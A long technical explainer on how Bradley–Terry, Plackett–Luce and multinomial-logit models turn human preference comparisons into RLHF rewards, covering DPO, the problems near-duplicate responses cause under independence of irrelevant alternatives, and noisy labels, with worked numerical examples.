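# Bradley–Terry and multinomial-logit models of human preference, and their limits for noisy, tied and close RLHF labels

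## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn comparisons into rewards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes an output good but people can say which of two they prefer. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and record which response is better. Developers usually convert many of these records into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. A reward is a single number that a model assigns to a response to a prompt. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high rewards.

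The formula makes two strong assumptions, that every comparison has a winner and that a response's chance of winning depends only on the reward gap, meaning its reward minus its rival's. But annotators make mistakes, disagree with one another, and often have to pick a winner between responses they cannot tell apart. How much harm this does depends on how the rewards are estimated from the comparisons.

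### The RLHF pipeline

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example questions and answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising hard for a proxy tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. OpenAI followed these steps for InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, using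 about 10,000 instruction examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

Lambert starts his history of learning from human feedback with TAMER, which learned a reward model from the scores people gave to an agent's actions. The current method comes mainly from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to choose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and then to summarising, web-assisted question answering and general dialogue, before ChatGPT made it famous. Comparisons have remained the common form of feedback because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are simple and fit naturally with probability models of choice.

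### A formula for paired comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the groundwork for those models in 1927. He supposed that an object, such as a lifted weight, makes a slightly different impression each time a person encounters it, and that someone comparing two objects reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The closer two objects are on the scale of impressions, the more often their order switches, so the distance between them can be estimated from the proportion of comparisons each one wins. Thurstone soon applied the method to things with no physical measure, such as statements about capital punishment.

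Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo took up the problem of ranking players from tournament results. He gave each player a positive strength s, set

Pr(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

and looked for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, in a paper on the design of experiments, and it carries their names. It leaves no probability for a draw, although later extensions add one, and it covers only two options at a time, which Duncan Luce's work of 1959 extended to longer lists.

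RLHF papers write each strength as e raised to a reward r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ(d). Elo chess ratings use the same formula in different units. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, equivalent to a reward gap of about 2.3.

| Reward gap d | Odds that A wins | Probability that A wins |
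|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.95 |

The curve is steepest around a reward gap of zero. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win probability, while increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

### Where the curve comes from

Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions produces this curve if the fluctuations have the right distribution. Suppose the annotator perceives each response's fixed reward plus random noise ε, which arises at the moment of judgement, and picks the response with the larger total. Economists call this a random-utility model. Response A wins when ε(B) is less than ε(A) + d, where d is A's reward minus B's.

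Let the two noise terms be independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Hold ε(A) at some value t for a moment. The noise on B then stays below t + d with probability exp(−e^(−t−d)). Averaging over all values of t, with the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) as the weight, and substituting u = e^(−t), gives

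Pr(A beats B) = ∫ exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. That is the Bradley–Terry model.

Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so telling them apart would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) attribute the preference for the logistic form to mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit.

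The same authors find that the early RLHF papers left open what the noise represents. They interpret it as variation between annotators. Each annotator has fixed biases and would always give the same answer to the same pair, so chance enters only when the developer draws an annotator from the population. But the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and each judgment varies randomly. A 73 per cent win rate for A can therefore mean that 27 per cent of people really prefer B, or that everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap of 1 in both cases.

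The width of the noise also sets the unit for rewards. If the noise were twice as wide, a reward gap of 2 would produce the win probability that a gap of 1 produces now. Since the noise isn't observed separately, the fitted gaps measure differences in quality relative to its width. Careless annotators judging very unequal responses can therefore produce the same small gaps as careful annotators judging nearly equal ones.

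### Fitting rewards to results

Suppose annotators prefer A to B in eight of ten comparisons, and B to C in seven of ten. Maximum likelihood picks the rewards that make these results most probable, and here it can match both observed proportions exactly. The gap between two rewards is the log of the odds, so A's reward is ln(8/2), about 1.39, above B's, and B's is ln(7/3), about 0.85, above C's. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that A beats C, a pair nobody compared, with odds of 8/2 × 7/3 = 28/3, or a probability of about 0.90.

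The prediction can fail. If annotators then compare A with C ten times and prefer A only six times, no set of three rewards reproduces all three records. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives the rewards under which each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. These rewards put A 0.71 above B and B 0.28 above C. The ranking is unchanged, but all three fitted win rates differ from the observed ones: 0.67 instead of 0.8 for A over B, 0.57 instead of 0.7 for B over C, and 0.73 instead of 0.6 for A over C.

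Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. If annotators compared each pair ten times and chose the preferred response seven times, every response would have ten wins, and the fit would give all three the same reward. The model would then predict a 50% chance of winning for each response in a pair, even though annotators chose one of them 70% of the time.

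Even a perfect fit determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C changes none of the differences or probabilities, so statisticians pick a convention such as r(C) = 0. Rewards for language models are even less constrained, because annotators nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, and adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence that a poem with a reward of 4 is better than a piece of code with a reward of 2. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping to one prompt per comparison and argue for comparisons across prompts, which would put rewards for different prompts on a common scale.

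There may also be no best fit. If B had beaten C ten times out of ten, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap between their rewards grew, so no finite gap would maximize it. In general, there is a single finite solution, up to the common constant, exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Otherwise, the responses can be split into two groups such that no member of the first ever lost to a member of the second, and adding any positive constant to every reward in the first group never lowers the likelihood. In the example with 8 and 7 wins, both responses in each neighbouring pair won at least twice, so chains of wins run in both directions and the solution is finite.

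### The reward-model loss

A reward model replaces the list of separate rewards with a network that computes r(x, y) for any prompt x and response y. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard design as a language model that reads the prompt and response and produces an output at every token, or word fragment. The output at the final token serves as the reward, and the others are discarded both in training and in later use.

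The training objective follows from the same likelihood. For one comparison, let d be the reward of the response that the annotator chose minus the reward of the one that the annotator rejected. The model gives the observed choice a probability of σ(d). Treating comparisons as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximising into minimising, which leaves a loss per comparison of

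L = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)).

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.693. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1 and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3, but rises to 3.05 when it is lower by 3. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, so each comparison pushes d up with a strength equal to the probability the model assigned to the other outcome. This push shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement-learning methods that trains a small reward model in this way, notes that the loss does not identify the zero point of the learned scale, because it depends only on differences between rewards.

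If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as its length and the number of sources it cites, then the reward gap is the same weighted sum applied to the differences in those features. The loss is then that of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, applied to the feature differences. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of p into 1 − p. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall worked out this version in 1973. A neural network learns its own features and combines them more flexibly, but the loss is the same function of the reward gap.

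### One comparison per response

Bradley and Terry had a few items and many comparisons of each. Some uses in AI still have similar data, such as Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of language models. When Sun and colleagues described it, the site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, and this is enough data to estimate it well.

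Reward-modelling datasets usually have more responses than comparisons. A dataset of N responses typically contains N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared once, with one other response. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate strengths, which grows as N log N. Ignoring constants, a million responses would need about 14 million comparisons, but such a dataset would have only half a million. The data also fail the condition for a finite fit. Each pair is compared only once and one response wins, so if each response had its own free reward, maximising the likelihood would push the reward gap in every pair to infinity. A single comparison also can't show whether the chosen response was far better or the annotator's choice was effectively random.

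Shared parameters make the fit possible. Changing the network's reward for one response also changes its rewards for similar responses, so comparisons of similar pairs act as repeated trials of the same contest. If a thousand pairs differ mainly in whether the response includes a worked example, and annotators prefer the example in 700 of them, the reward that the network attaches to worked examples settles near 0.85, the natural log of the 7-to-3 odds. Each label records only which response won, so the 70 per cent rate emerges only when the labels are pooled. Sports analysts use the same principle when they rate a new team from its players and budget before it has played a match.

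Pooling works only as long as the network treats those pairs as similar. A network with enough capacity to recognise each pair individually can widen every gap in its training data, and the runaway solution returns. That is one plausible reason why, as Lambert reports, the most common practice is to train on the preference data for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, offers some direct evidence for this practice. Its developers tried longer schedules for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter network and got the best results from a single pass. The reward model in *OR Else* was trained on its 8,000 pairs three times, but the developers froze the underlying language model and trained only about a million parameters on top, which leaves much less room for memorising.

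Sun and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the error in the predicted preference probabilities goes to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume that a true reward exists, that it is a smooth function of a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response (an embedding), and that training comes close to the best network available. Under these assumptions, learning is possible in principle even with one comparison per response. The theorem is a weak guide to how much data is enough, though. The main term in the error bound shrinks as n raised to the power −k/(k + m), where k measures smoothness and m is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With k = 4 and m = 2,048, the width of the embedding in *OR Else*, doubling the data reduces that term by just over 0.1 per cent. Reward models in use evidently do better, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than 2,048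 independent qualities, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and its derivation relies on the fact that preference probabilities under that assumption depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

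Let p(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives to response y, and q(y|x) the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(p(y|x) / q(y|x)),

with both averages over responses that the language model itself writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from q, and β sets the price of moving. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and gathering the terms into one logarithm gives

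average of log[ p(y|x) / (q(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)) ] − log Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of q(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the expression in the denominator a proper probability distribution. The first term is then itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

p(y|x) = q(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

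Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x) / q(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every text that the model could write. But it depends on the prompt alone, which makes it one of the per-prompt constants that drop out of a Bradley–Terry comparison. For a chosen response c and a rejected response j, the gap is

d = β log(p(c|x) / q(c|x)) − β log(p(j|x) / q(j|x)),

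and the DPO loss is −log σ(d), the reward-model loss with this gap put in. Take β = 0.1. If training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by e^5 and divided that of the rejected one by e^5, then d equals 1 and the implied probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73.

DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it falls whenever the gap widens, even if both responses become less likely. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice, with the rejected response's probability falling further. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator saw. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO penalizes departure from the reference model only implicitly. The penalty holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the model during training, and they see this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement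 learning with an explicit penalty.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is dispensable because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and they propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative. Correct rankings are enough for picking the best of several finished responses, since any increasing transformation of the rewards picks the same winner. But training against a penalty also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Under the formula for the best policy, a gap of d changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 148 for a gap of 0.5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 1. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but doubles the gap on a near tie would therefore train a very different language model.

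### Use in 2025 and 2026

The Bradley–Terry loss is still commonly used to train scalar reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, calls it the most common objective for reward models, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, from April, calls it the standard recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports using it to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human-labelled pairs for a December 2025 model.

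The same company's other reports show a shift to generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) uses one, and its developers cite several recent papers in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) made the same change. Its 235-billion-parameter reward model reads two responses together, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. The developers run it on all pairs of responses to a prompt. These systems still learn from comparisons between responses, but the reward no longer comes from a single number computed for each response in isolation.

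DPO also still uses the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert recommends DPO and its relatives on machine-generated preferences as the starting point for most practitioners, though he judges reinforcement learning slightly stronger in head-to-head studies. Many of the labels in such work do not come from annotators. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models of 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Responses are thus labelled by the size of the model that produced them instead of by a judgement of each pair, and the large difference in ability keeps most pairs from being close. Lambert notes that the leading closed laboratories have not published their full training recipes, so their methods are harder to establish.

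When people or language models judge the pairs, developers of Bradley–Terry reward models treat label quality as an open problem. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), which is about giving training examples unequal weights, uses reward modelling as its test case because preference data are noisy, come from many sources and are often labelled by language models. Its loss is still −log σ(d).

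## What changes when annotators choose from more than two responses?

Annotators sometimes see several responses to a prompt and either pick a favourite or rank them all. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, so it seems an efficient way to collect them. The Bradley–Terry model extends easily to such lists, but the extension adds an assumption that places no constraint on pairs. When a list contains near-duplicates, this assumption can lead the fitted model to give a lower reward to the kind of response most people prefer.

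### Choosing one response from a list

The multinomial-logit model makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to the response's reward:

Pr(i chosen from the list) = e^(r(i)) / Σ e^(r(j)),

where the sum runs over every response j on the list. With only A and B on it, A's probability is e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

In 1959, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from one assumption, now known as Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on the list. Let v(i) be the odds of choosing option i over a fixed reference option. Under the axiom, v(i) does not depend on the list, so the choice probabilities on every list are proportional to the v's. Because probabilities add up to one, the probability of choosing i is v(i) divided by the sum of the v's for all options on the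 list. Writing v as e^r gives the multinomial logit. The derivation requires every option to have some chance of being chosen.

In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden made the model practical for predicting choices such as how people travel to work. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026), a paper on travel choices, describes the standard version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of observed attributes and the weights are estimated by maximum likelihood. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each response's reward produces this model, just as it produces the Bradley–Terry curve for pairs. The choice between Gumbel and normal noise hardly matters for pairs, but it does matter with three or more options because, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes, Luce's axiom then holds only if the noise is Gumbel.

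### The probability of a ranking

Robin Plackett published the corresponding model of rankings in 1975. In the Plackett–Luce model, the annotator picks the best response by the multinomial-logit rule, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining responses until one is left.

Let the rewards of A, B and C be 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that e^r is 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38. The three rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 2/3, the same as Bradley–Terry gives for A against B alone. With only two responses, the one not chosen first must come second, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

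The probability of a ranking depends on whether the annotator works from the best response down or from the worst up. An annotator who starts by discarding the worst response, with probabilities proportional to e^(−r), produces the ranking A, C, B with probability 0.23, while one who starts by picking the best produces it with probability 0.19. Few labelling instructions specify which order to use.

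### Two ways to train on a ranking

Developers can fit rewards to a ranking of K responses by maximising its Plackett–Luce probability, or they can split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. OpenAI used the pairwise method for InstructGPT. In the example, the full-ranking loss for A, B, C is −log(8/21), about 0.97, and the pairwise losses add up to −log(2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5), about 1.03.

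The losses differ because the split treats the three pairs as independent comparisons, even though their evidence overlaps. Independent comparisons would have an 18 per cent chance of producing a cycle in the example, which is impossible in a ranking. The split still recovers the right rewards given enough data, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. With either method, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ranked lists. They measure the error only along directions in which the compared responses differ, because comparisons give no information about other directions. Their bound for the full-ranking method is worse by a factor of about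 K², but they suspect the proof is loose. With enough data, the full-ranking estimate is more precise, as the general theory of maximum likelihood implies. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 lists, its error was smaller as n grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per list than with four. The theory is meant for short lists, and the paper cites advice against asking people to compare more than seven options.

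Accurate weights do not guarantee a good choice of response. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. They avoid this loss by lowering the estimated value of behaviour that the comparisons cover poorly, and they see InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference model as serving the same purpose.

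All these results assume that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. If they don't, the more efficient estimator can be the less reliable one.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Economists call the property behind Luce's axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). Under IIA, the odds between two responses stay the same when others are added, so a new response must reduce every existing response's share of choices by the same proportion. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning* describes this restriction as often violated in practice.

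Gérard Debreu objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and his objection is now usually explained with buses. Travellers who are indifferent between a car and a red bus take each one half the time. If a blue bus joins the route, IIA predicts that a third will choose each option, so the car will lose a third of its users even though the new bus differs from the red one only in colour.

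*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a text version of the problem. A language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs while half prefer cats. When the choice is between "dog" and "cat", each answer wins half the time. If "feline" is added, "dog" should still win half the time and the cat lovers should split evenly between the two synonyms, which raises the odds of "dog" against "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1. A multinomial logit with equal rewards keeps those odds at 1:1 and gives each answer a probability of one third. Language is especially prone to this problem because almost any message has many near-equivalents.

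### How near-duplicates reverse the rewards

Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer type 1 responses, 40 per cent prefer type 2, and nobody cares which response of their preferred type they get. If annotators choose from two type 1 responses and one type 2 response, those who prefer type 1 split evenly between its two responses, so the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 per cent of choices. The multinomial logit fits these shares exactly by giving type 2 a higher reward than type 1, by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. With one response of each type, it would instead give type 1 the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

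Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from longer lists into pairs, though they warn that this may also have flaws. Whether it works here depends on what the annotators recorded. If they ranked the whole list, the pairs containing one response of each type show the correct 60:40 split. If they only named a favourite, the obvious conversion pairs it with each loser. A type 2 favourite yields two wins over type 1, but a type 1 favourite yields only one win over type 2. Type 2 therefore averages 0.8 wins per list and type 1 averages 0.6, so the fitted gap is again ln(4/3) in type 2's favour.

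Full-ranking likelihood makes a different error. Let a be e raised to type 1's lead in reward. If people order responses of the same type at random, the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

1.2 ln a − ln(2a + 1) − 0.6 ln(a + 1),

which peaks at a = 2. The fit gets the order right but exaggerates the gap.

| Training data and method | Type 1's reward minus type 2's | Implied share preferring type 1 |
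|---|---|---|
| Favourite only, multinomial logit | −0.29 | 43% |
| Favourite only, paired with each loser | −0.29 | 43% |
| Whole ranking, full-ranking likelihood | 0.69 | 67% |
| Whole ranking, split into pairs | 0.41 | 60% |

Duplicates thus lower a type's reward when annotators name only a favourite, and raise it under the full-ranking likelihood. If the population split 55 to 45 and the less popular type had the two responses, the full-ranking fit would even put that type slightly ahead. Splitting complete rankings into pairs loses some information when Plackett–Luce holds, but in this population it is the only one of the four methods that recovers the true share.

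Proposition 4 of *RLHF and IIA* generalises the favourite-only case. A base model writes the K responses on each list, and a fraction ζ of its output is type 1. Let p be the share of people who prefer type 1. For K of three or more, if

p < F(ζ), where F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K),

then the trained model's probability of writing a type 1 response goes to zero as the dataset grows. F(ζ) is the average share of type 1 responses on lists that contain both types. Training therefore fails when a type's share of those lists exceeds its share of supporters. A mixed pair always contains one response of each type, so for K = 2 the formula gives one half, and training would abandon type 1 only if a minority preferred it.

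In the simulations, 60 per cent of people preferred type 1 and the base model wrote it 80 per cent of the time. F(0.8) is 0.60 for lists of three, exactly equal to the share of people who preferred type 1, and exceeds that share for lists of four (0.66) and five (0.70). Models trained on pairs consistently wrote type 1 responses, while those trained on larger lists consistently wrote type 2. This happened because the base model was good at writing what most people liked, so it filled the lists with type 1 responses that competed with each other.

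The fall reaches zero partly because, in the paper's objective, the penalty for leaving the base model loses weight relative to reward as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the fall is limited but can still be large. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of ln(4/3) in the wrong direction multiplies the odds in favour of type 2 by about 18. A second proposition establishes the same condition for DPO.

### A test with a language model

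Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added some background. One training set contained 800 pairs, with one answer from each model, and the other contained 800 lists of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the annotator. For each query, the researchers asked it to choose the best concise answer with probability 0.3 and the best informative answer with probability 0.7. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both sets.

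The researchers trained the reward models from a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. Models trained on pairs picked the annotator's choice about 70 per cent of the time. Those trained on lists of four did so less than 50 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher reward. IIA explains why they favoured GPT-3.5. When three GPT-4 answers share 70 per cent of the choices, each gets about 23 per cent, less than the single GPT-3.5 answer's 30 per cent.

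The experiment is good evidence that a realistically designed network does not correct the error by itself. The annotator was simulated and the results average only three training runs, though the researchers report similar results with other prompts. They chose the three-to-one lists to expose the fault, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary ranking data contain lists this lopsided.

### How far pairs avoid the problem

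Most preference data consist of pairs, so there is no third response to affect the odds between the two. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs and then optimising the reward. Their result for reward models requires lists of at least three responses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* therefore describes it too broadly when it cites their paper as showing that reward models trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption misrank responses when one category has many near-duplicates.

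Some other training methods fail even when annotators compare only two responses. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. If 60 per cent of people prefer type 1, the method trains the model to make each type 1 message 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 message. With ten messages of type 1 and M of type 2, type 1 then has a total probability of 15/(15 + M). This is the intended 60 per cent when M is 10, but 13 per cent when M is 100. Xu and colleagues expect a bias towards long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one. They prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, which also compares the probabilities of responses directly. DPO avoids this failure on pairs by measuring each probability relative to the reference model, which already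 divides its probability among the paraphrases.

Near-duplicates can also affect an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit when annotators have different tastes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. The standard fit then orders responses by their average win rate against all the others, so the order depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 50 per cent prefer A to C, and 65 per cent prefer B to C. A's win rates add up to 1.10 and B's to 1.05, which puts A first. If a copy of C is added and everyone's preferences stay the same, the totals become 1.60 for A and 1.70 for B, which puts B first.

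Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset. If C and its copy each count half, the totals return to 1.10 and 1.05. They prove that their weighted fit is robust to approximate copies. In a case study that used answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. The method needs a similarity measure, such as the distance between two texts' embeddings, that matches annotators' views of which answers are the same.

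*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates a related reversal on synthetic preferences. When the options were R and B, RLHF training put nearly all the probability on B, the majority's choice. When the data included a third option, G, training put nearly all the probability on R. The paper proposes using a maximal lottery instead, which is a random choice weighted so that no rival beats it on average in majority comparisons. The lottery favored B in both cases. The paper concludes from this that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA, in the sense used for voting rules, but two cases cannot establish that. If adding G had created a majority cycle, in which B beat R, R beat G and G beat B, the lottery would also have moved probability away from B.

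### Models without IIA

Economists have long had models that let similar options compete more closely with each other. One of them, the nested logit, sorts options into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated noise. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026), which is about home delivery, explains that when a retailer withdraws an option, demand goes mainly to the others in the same nest instead of spreading evenly. In the usual formula, a nest attracts choices in proportion to (Σ e^(r/λ))^λ, where the sum covers its members and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model is the multinomial logit. As λ approaches 0, what duplicates add to their nest's appeal shrinks to zero.

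If "cat" and "feline" share one nest, "dog" is in another, and all rewards are equal, the model gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is 0.33 at λ = 1, 0.41 at λ = 0.5 and close to 0.5 when λ is near 0. In the example with two type 1 responses and one type 2, the fitted lead of type 1 becomes ln(1.5) − λ ln 2, which is positive whenever λ is below about 0.58. Lists with only that mix of types can't determine both λ and the lead, so the developer would also need lists with other mixes and a way of deciding which responses belong together. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, from July 2026, recommends nests of semantically similar responses but reports no known RLHF method that uses them.

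The mixed logit instead lets the weights on a response's attributes vary from person to person and averages the choice probabilities over the population. The averaged probabilities can violate IIA even though each person's choices satisfy it. The population with 60 per cent type 1 supporters is an extreme case, with two kinds of people who each have overwhelmingly strong tastes. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the mixed logit to preference optimisation, citing McFadden and Kenneth Train's 2000 result that a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions. But the developer has to choose a distribution for the weights and estimate it from the data.

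Pairs may not contain enough information for that kind of estimate. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit, which replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise that may be correlated across responses. The paper proves that for any such model, infinitely many others predict exactly the same pairwise choices. In the pet example, every pair among "dog", "cat" and "feline" splits evenly, just as it would for three unrelated answers of equal popularity. The difference appears only when people choose among all three and "dog" wins half the time. The paper also proves that best-of-three choices are enough to identify the correlations. Pairwise comparisons therefore protect a standard reward model from near-duplicates, but they lack the information needed to fit a better model.

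The practical gains so far are small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave their models a person's ranking of four items and tested whether they could predict which of two other items that person preferred. On synthetic data with equally popular but strongly correlated items, the probit trained on three-way choices was right 79 per cent of the time, while the logit and a probit trained on pairwise choices did no better than chance. On real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, the three-way probit beat the logit by at most two percentage points. None of these datasets contained responses from language models.

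The number of three-way rankings needed also grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and it provably cannot grow much more slowly when every correlation is free. Collecting that many may be feasible for a sushi menu, but if each response appears only once in a preference dataset, one would have to estimate the correlations from features that responses share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried this on the film data with text embeddings as the features, and the three-way probit was no more accurate than the logit.

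## How often are preference labels noisy, tied or close, and why?

Comparing two responses at a time keeps near-duplicates from distorting most reward models, but the labels are still unreliable. In the main RLHF datasets, two people who judge the same pair pick the same response roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The Bradley–Terry model predicts part of this disagreement. The rest comes from mistakes and guesses, which the model does not describe, and from real differences between people.

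### Choice randomness and label flips

If response A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about 45 per cent of labels will favour B. Those labels are not errors under the model, and they become rarer as the reward gap grows.

In a label flip, the annotator's considered judgement favours A but the recorded label favours B. The annotator may have misread a response, lost concentration or misunderstood the question. Such slips need not depend on the reward gap. If annotators flip 10 per cent of their labels on every kind of pair, A wins with probability

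0.9 σ(d) + 0.1 (1 − σ(d)) = 0.1 + 0.8 σ(d).

If 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random, response A's win rate over B falls from 55 to 54 per cent when A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.2 higher, and from 95 to 86 per cent when it is 3 higher. No score gap can raise the win rate above 90 per cent. Flips are therefore easiest to detect on pairs where one response is clearly better.

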